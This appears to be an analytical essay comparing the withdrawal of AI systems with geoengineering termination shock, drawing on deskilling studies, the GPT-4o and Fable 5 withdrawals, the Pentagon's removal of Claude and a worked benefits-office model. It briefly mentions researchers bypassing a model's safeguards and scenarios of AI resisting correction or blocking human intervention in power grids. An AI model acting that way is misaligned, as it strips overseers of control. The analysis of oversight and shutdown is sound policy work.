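| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors used it in more than a thousand examinations, but their performance did not measurably improve with it or decline after its removal. They seem to be a clear case of doctors using software without coming to depend on it.

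The inexperienced doctors benefited while they had the software. Almost none of that gain remained after the removal once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, such as the later patients being older and fewer of them having inflammatory bowel disease. Without the adjustment, the doctors appear to have kept more than half of the gain. They had also been practising for well over a year by then and might have been expected to improve anyway. There was no comparison group that never had the software, so nobody can tell whether using it held them back.

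Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. But the two studies may not conflict. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval extends to a 24% drop in the odds of finding a polyp. That would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The Norwegian study is therefore evidence against a very large lasting loss, but not against a moderate one.

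Other evidence is more encouraging but thin. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six Polish doctors and found that those who had trained with the software did better in later, independent colonoscopies than those with conventional training. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, though growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

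### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Real withdrawals differ from these experiments because people can look for ways around them. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

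The recovery doesn't prove that the programmers could manage without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found greater use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some of them were probably still using it. ChatGPT was only four months old, which left little time for anyone's skills to fade.

Even the initial drop is uncertain. In a later version of their study, with more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers' output briefly rose after the ban, while experienced programmers did less routine work. Italy's ban shows how quickly people find workarounds, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much they depended on the tool.

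### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Many objected, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. OpenAI later said that some paying customers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

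*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts tagged #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence, such as working routines built around GPT-4o, and about 27% described emotional attachment. One user in a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". In Japanese and English comments collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), some people described losing a friend or companion, while others complained about the new model's reasoning.

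These posts are good evidence that some people were upset, but they don't reliably show how many. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts also can't show whether anyone's work got worse, because nobody measured that.

OpenAI limited the use of GPT-4o even while still offering it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for such conversations could therefore lose access to it during one.

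OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. The company said it had used the earlier complaints to improve the personality of newer models and that most use had moved to GPT-5.2. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. About 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates demand, because it is a share of all users and only paying customers could select the model.

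Software developers kept some access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets their programs call its models. On 17 February the company also removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left dated from November 2024, before several updates, so it was not quite the model that people had been protesting about.

Most users replaced GPT-4o with a newer model from the same company. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement for long-time users of the old one. That seems right for emotional attachment, since people can miss the old model even if the new one is better at every task. For practical work, the evidence doesn't show whether the disruption lasted days or months.

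### Fable 5 disappears for 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version that had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

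The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models could find the same weaknesses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Developers who had been trying Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older Opus models, according to The Next Web, which called this a significant downgrade for coding. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reported that MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, had become one of the most popular among Kilo's customers since the news broke. Kilo sells access to that model, so there is some reason to doubt the claim. Still, switching seems to have been easy, partly because Anthropic's other models were unaffected and partly because three days is too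 short to build much around a new model.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter from Anthropic that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Those requests then went to the older Opus 4.8. For the first week, subscribers could spend only half of their usual allowance on Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that one testing group's debugging score for the model had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, but nobody had independently verified this.

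The interruption may also have affected which company people chose afterwards. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, thought in July that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. This is one person's impression, but a customer who has lost a service overnight might plausibly hesitate to rely on it again.

### The Pentagon takes months to remove Claude

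Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A customer that has built a model into its own work needs much longer to remove it. According to *Is Claude A Supply Chain Risk?* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin Procter, American defence and security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* lists the health department, a NASA laboratory and national laboratories among others that had tested or adopted it.

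Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop these limits. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The same day, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, but that it would keep serving the department for up to six months to allow a smooth transition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports a further order on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

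The president wanted the use of Claude to end immediately, but the six-month timeline suggests that officials did not expect to manage without it right away. However, a large organisation can take that long to replace almost any software.

The Pentagon based the label on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still left the military free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

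On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under the other law. The majority accepted that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the military considered necessary. The Pentagon was therefore withdrawing Claude partly because it did not want to depend on a supplier that could limit what it did.

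The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that this ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude but did not bar it from the rest of the government. The removal was apparently unfinished more than three weeks after the deadline. Civilian agencies had also reported phasing Claude out, but as of April the president's post had led to no government-wide instructions, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

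The public record covers the orders and lawsuits in detail but contains little about how analysts and planners managed without Claude. The slow removal gave them time to move their work to something else, which probably limited the disruption. The slow pace also makes any loss of performance hard to see from outside.

### When there is nothing to switch to

No study or event has yet combined long dependence on an AI system with the loss of every substitute. In the studies, students, online participants and doctors lost their AI with nothing to replace it, but they had used it for a limited time and for one kind of task. Some of GPT-4o's users had relied on it for more than a year before it was withdrawn, but they could switch to a similar model the same day.

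Switching was easy because each withdrawal affected only one company or one model. Anthropic warned that the government would essentially halt all new releases if it applied the standard behind the Fable 5 order to the whole industry, but even then, models already in use would have kept running. Withdrawing many systems at once would be much harder to work around, and a workaround like the one in Italy would fail if no service abroad were still running.

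People in these cases also still had plenty of fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures needed to do a task without the AI. The Turkish students still had maths teachers, and the experienced doctors had learned to find polyps long before they had the software. The evidence that AI can leave people worse at a task is fairly good for students who use it without safeguards and still weak for doctors. None of it comes from a workplace where everyone had always done the job with AI.

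## How far the comparison with AI holds

No published work seems to compare the withdrawal of AI with termination shock. The closest is *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* (Kaminov, 2026), a personal newsletter essay that coins "AI Withdrawal Shock" for a rapid decline in how well institutions work after they lose AI they have come to depend on. It doesn't mention geoengineering, and Kaminov describes it as a conceptual framework rather than a report of new results. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025) covers geoengineering and AI in one chapter, but its theme is the difference between risk and uncertainty. The worry about losing a technology that people depend on is much older than either work.

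### Fifty years of the same worry

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the psychotherapist program Eliza in the 1960s, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that once people have built a structure around a computer, they can't remove the computer "without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Carr, 2008, *Eliza's World*). He admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment.

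Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that American society didn't need computers to survive after the war, but that business and government adopted them so eagerly that it soon did. If he was right, a society that had never adopted computers would have been perfectly liveable, but switching them off in 1976 would not have produced that society.

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage. It still seemed true, and people are better off with printing, so he concluded that indispensability alone is no reason to worry. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself, but a weaker one to a worry about withdrawal, because thousands of printers owned their own presses and no company could have stopped them all at once.

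In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes a much darker version, in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

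The passage assumes machines that do everything better than people, so it is not a forecast about today's chatbots. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a similar world, in which AI runs everything and then stops working, perhaps because it has modified itself. People can't operate its factories and must rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. The paper leaves open whether this would threaten humanity's existence. Like the early simulations of a halt to SAI, it assumes extreme dependence.

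*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that people will lose the power to order a halt. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, other states and companies would be in a similar position, and those that held back from using AI would lose out to those that didn't. The paper suggests that this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, without any AI system seizing power.

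Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so fallback capacity can begin to shrink before the AI arrives. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, an assumption that a withdrawal of AI would break. Kulveit and colleagues therefore help to explain why people might fail to withdraw AI, but say less about what would happen if people did withdraw it.

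### A thousand cases a day

An invented example shows how the gap could grow. A benefits office has 100 staff, who each handle ten cases a day. They can just keep up with the 1,000 cases that arrive. The office then brings in an AI system to take on whatever the staff do not. It stops replacing everyone who leaves, and the remaining staff get less practice, so the number of cases they could handle without AI shrinks by 10% a year. Demand grows by 5% a year. After n years,

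$$\text{capacity} = 1000\times0.9^n, \qquad \text{demand} = 1000\times1.05^n$$

| Years with AI | Cases staff could handle alone | Cases arriving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 2 | 810 | 1,103 | 293 |
| 5 | 590 | 1,276 | 686 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,629 | 1,280 |

The office deals with every case on the day it arrives, so its results don't show the gap. If the AI stops for good after five years, the staff can handle 590 of the 1,276 cases, or 46%.

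Compared with the earlier state, the staff can handle 410 fewer cases, and 276 more arrive. Together these make up the gap of 686.

The comparison with the no-deployment path depends on what the office would have done without AI. If it had hired enough people to keep up, it would be handling all 1,276 cases a day, and the whole shortfall would result from adopting AI and then losing it. If its budget had kept capacity at 1,000, it would be leaving 276 cases a day undone anyway, and only the other 410 would result from adopting and losing AI. An analyst has to guess how many people the office would have hired, much as a climate modeller has to guess what emissions would have been without SAI.

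The time needed to recover also depends on the target. Suppose that the office can train enough people to add 100 cases of daily capacity each year:

| Target | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| The old capacity of 1,000 cases | 4.1 years |
| Demand on the day of the halt, 1,276 cases | 6.9 years |
| Demand that keeps growing by 5% a year | Never |

In the last case, the gap narrows to about 490 after ten years and then widens again, because by then demand is growing by more than 100 cases a year. Adding 150 cases of capacity a year would close the gap in about ten years. The old capacity is the easiest target to reach, but the office would then still leave at least 276 cases undone every day.

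### Undo, but back to what?

Designers of AI agents have met the same ambiguity on a much smaller scale. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to carry out a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. At each step, the agent receives

$$r - \beta\, d(s;s')$$

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the actual state of the world, s, and a baseline state, s′, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. The designer has to say what the baseline is. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

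| Baseline | State of the world | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent began | The earlier state, with 1,000 cases arriving and staff able to handle them all |
| Inaction | As it would be if the agent had never acted | The no-deployment path |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The office if it had halted the AI one step sooner |

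The starting-state baseline can lead an agent to interfere with changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have made the starting state unreachable. An office would have to turn away 276 people a day to preserve its own starting state, even though the AI did not cause them to apply.

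With the inaction baseline, the agent may undo its own good work. In another simulation, an agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. The agent then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have done without the agent. Nobody should want this kind of undoing in real life. If a hospital's AI found a cancer that the doctors would have missed, fully restoring what would have happened without the AI would include letting the patient die.

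Stepwise inaction avoids both faults but can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. An office that compares each month only with the month before can similarly overlook a slow loss of skill. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by taking the world where the agent acted and the world where it did not, running both forward with the agent inactive, and comparing what happens.

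The office can use the same method to decide whether to use the AI for a sixth year. If it halts after year five and starts rebuilding, its staff can handle 690 cases a day by the end of year six. If it halts a year later, they can handle 531 at that point. The extra year therefore reduces daily capacity by 159 cases, but everybody gets an answer during that year. This is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to halt, because the previous five years are the same in both futures.

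Krakovna and colleagues also found a better measure than whether a change is reversible. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for a hundred broken vases as for one. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become, on average, for the agent to reach each possible state. A state N steps away scores γᴺ, where γ is at most 1. With a γ of 0.9 per year, the office's old capacity, 4.1 years away, would score 0.65, while a skill that nobody alive could teach would score zero. Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures only in very simple simulated worlds. The baselines clarify what people mean by undoing a deployment, but they don't provide the numbers needed to measure it.

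### Where the comparison breaks down

The office does resemble an SAI programme in that a gap grows while either is running, even though the figures people watch look fine. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* applies the term "latent risk" to SAI, and it fits the office too. A halt after one year would leave the office 150 cases short, which overtime might largely cover. Stopping a young SAI programme likewise does little harm, because the gap is still small.

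The gaps have partly different causes, though. SAI doesn't add carbon dioxide to the air, except perhaps by weakening the effort to cut emissions, whereas using AI can directly wear down people's skills. In the office, the 276 extra cases correspond to the greenhouse gases. The other 410 come from how the office hired and trained its staff, so it could have prevented them.

No physical law determines the rebound in the AI case either. A climate scientist who knows the masked forcing can estimate the warming after a halt from the ocean's heat capacity. An office has no similar way to estimate how fast its staff will lose their skills, and the 10% in the example is invented. The true figure could be close to zero for some tasks, as it seems to have been for the experienced Norwegian doctors. An office can also simplify its forms, bring back retired staff or deal with urgent cases first.

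People debating a pause in AI development sometimes predict another kind of rebound, called overhang, in which progress speeds up sharply once the pause ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for such jumps elsewhere and found them uncommon, with land speed records as a partial exception. That finding is about developing technologies rather than using them, but it is another reason not to assume that technologies rebound as temperatures do.

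The timing of the harm is almost the reverse. A company can stop an online service in seconds, and an office that relies on it has nothing like the haze that gives an SAI programme time to restart. The table compares a halt to the SAI programme masking 3 W/m² with the loss of the service in the office, assuming that demand stays at 1,276 cases and the office adds 100 cases of capacity a year.

| Time after the halt | Added warming | Cases left undone each day |
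|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.00 °C | 686 |
| 3 months | 0.01 °C | 661 |
| 1 year | 0.14 °C | 586 |
| 5 years | 1.01 °C | 186 |
| 10 years | 1.46 °C | 0 |

A short interruption is therefore worse with AI. If the service is down for an hour, the office loses an hour of the AI's work, while pausing SAI flights for that long has practically no effect. After a permanent halt, the office can recover within years if it manages to train people, but the warming caused by ending SAI remains.

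Rival systems can also fill much of the gap. Most people who lost GPT-4o or Fable 5 could switch to another model the same day. If another supplier could take 500 of the office's 686 cases, only 186 would be left undone. Rival AI systems work like spare SAI fleets, except that they already run as businesses, so no government has to pay for them to stand idle. But they fail together if they all rely on the same data centres or come under the same government order.

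Stopping is itself sometimes harder with AI. A model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and once a developer has published them, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. The developer can shut down its own service but can't recall the copies. The essay *Un-unpluggability* lists the ease of copying software among the reasons AI is hard to shut down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that if malicious people had an AI, nobody else would be able to switch it off. With geoengineering, by contrast, grounded aircraft are easy to see, and the haze clears on its own. Kaminov wants societies to keep open-weight models as a reserve in case companies withdraw theirs. Such copies would protect the office from losing its AI, but they would also prevent a government from getting rid of a dangerous model.

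The remedies also differ. People can avoid termination shock by restarting the injections in time, which makes sense after an attack or an accident. But if they halted an AI system because it was dangerous, restarting it would bring back the danger. They would need to replace it with an older version, a different system or their own staff. Restarting the AI system makes sense only if the halt was a mistake or somebody has fixed the problem.

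### Making AI easier to withdraw

Existing rules deal mainly with stopping AI systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it stops in a safe state. It also quotes a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people should be able to decommission harmful AI safely. But the paper warns that shutting down AI built into power grids, communications or finance might be impossible without enormous disruption. A power company could have a working stop button and still not know how to run the grid without the AI.

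The office would have to measure the gap to find out. Kaminov proposes that hospitals, utilities, banks and governments regularly practise working without their best AI tools, and assess whether they could manage for a week, a month or a year. If the office did this one day a month, it would delay 686 cases, about 2.6% of its monthly work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other statistics, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI. These would help to track human influence, but they don't show how well people could cope with a halt.

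The office could then limit the gap to, for example, 300 cases, in which case it would have to act shortly after the second year. To stay within that limit in year five, it would need about 98 practised workers instead of 59, so that it could handle 976 cases without AI. An office with no AI would need 128. The office would therefore give up more than half of its staff savings, which is a lot to ask of a manager when the AI is working well.

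Ranking cases by urgency greatly reduces the fallback staff needed. If 40% of cases are urgent, the staff can still handle all 510 urgent cases a day in year five, and could keep up until almost the end of year six. After that, the office would have to stop cutting its staff or accept that a halt would harm people with urgent cases.

Staff also need to practise working without AI, but a hospital drill on real cases might mean that some patients get worse care that day, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps once they no longer had the software. Practising on old cases would avoid this, though it may not prepare people as well. Kaminov also proposes that companies keep AI-written code and procedures in a form that qualified people can understand, which would take up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

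A staged withdrawal spreads the harm over time. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, warns that a full shutdown is more likely than targeted restrictions to break customers' software and drive them to competitors. The office could return cases to staff only as fast as it could train them. If demand stopped growing, nobody would go without an answer, but the handover would take 6.9 years. Meanwhile, the office would pay for both recruits and AI, and the AI, if faulty, would keep making decisions.

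Companies also need a plan for customers who are emotionally attached to a product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds that companies face few expectations or requirements to help users when an AI companion service ends. It suggests insurance schemes to keep the servers running, or contracts that oblige the company to publish the code. If the company published the companion's model as well, it could not recall the model later.

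Some harms are too serious for a staged withdrawal, and it is better to decide which ones before a crisis. For the cases that staff can't take, the choice is between the AI and nobody. If mistakes affect only the case in hand, an immediate halt does less harm when the AI's rate of harmful errors is above

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of leaving a case undone}}{\text{cost of a harmful error}}$$

If leaving a routine case undone costs $100 and a harmful error costs $10,000, the break-even rate of harmful errors is 1%. For an urgent case that costs $5,000 to leave undone, it is 50%. The office might therefore stop using the AI at once for routine cases and phase it out for urgent ones.

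The formula fails if the damage can spread beyond the individual case. An AI system that breaks into other computers or resists correction may need to be shut down within minutes, however large the backlog of cases becomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which AI systems running power grids block human intervention. Countries then pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and public services deteriorate. Officials would have little time to debate acceptable losses during such a crisis. *Deployment Corrections* notes that organisations should define their own reasonable risk tolerances where no established guidelines exist, and that these could help set the threshold for a shutdown. A rule fixed in advance will still sometimes cause a disruptive halt over a false alarm, and the people who write it won't foresee every kind of harm.

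### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat to switch off an AI system is less credible if everyone knows that a halt would be very disruptive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A supplier that knows this can raise its prices or ignore complaints. *Un-unpluggability* observes that anyone who would lose out from a halt also has a reason to resist it. One reader of that essay predicted that switching the systems off would become unthinkable even if everyone agreed there was a 1% chance that somebody or something would use them to wipe out humanity. That is speculation, but governments have accepted smaller risks for much smaller conveniences.

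Promising a slow, orderly withdrawal could make this worse. A customer that commits to a six-month phase-out also tells its supplier that it will keep paying for six months. Parker and Irvine saw a similar problem with SAI, where the obstacles that prevent a sudden halt could also keep a harmful programme going.

The objection is weaker against fallback capacity, because a threat to halt is believable when halting does less harm than putting up with the problem. Suppose that a supplier's misconduct harms the office as much as leaving 200 cases a day undone. With a gap of 686, switching the system off would do the office more harm than the misconduct, and the supplier may guess this. With a gap of 150, the office would be better off switching it off. The office could also bluff, since a supplier can count the cases its AI handles but not how many the staff could take back. But keeping the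 gap secret to make a bluff possible would also hide it from the applicants, who would go without an answer if the system were switched off.
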